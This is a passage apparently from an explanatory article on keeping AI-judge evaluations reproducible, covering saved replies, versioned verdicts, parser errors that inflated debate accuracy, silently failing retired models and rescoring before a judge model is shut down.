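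This calculation is possible only if the builders saved the January replies with everything else the judge needs, such as the airline's policy at the time. They should also store a version number with every verdict, covering the exact model, the prompt, the settings and the program that extracts the verdict. That program can distort results. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which two judges debated, the program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debate, but the researchers had not logged the unreadable verdicts, so they could not say how much of the gain was real. Some applications in Kim's study gave no sign that a retired model had failed, including one that identified every dog as a golden retriever. A judge's shutdown could go unnoticed in the same way if its program returns "pass" after an error.

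Rescoring a random sample is usually enough for averages, but rankings and decisions about individual items require rescoring every item involved. If the provider has announced that it will shut down the old judge's model, the builders should run the old and new judges on the same recent items before it does. An open model avoids this deadline because the builders can keep a copy and run it for as long as they need.
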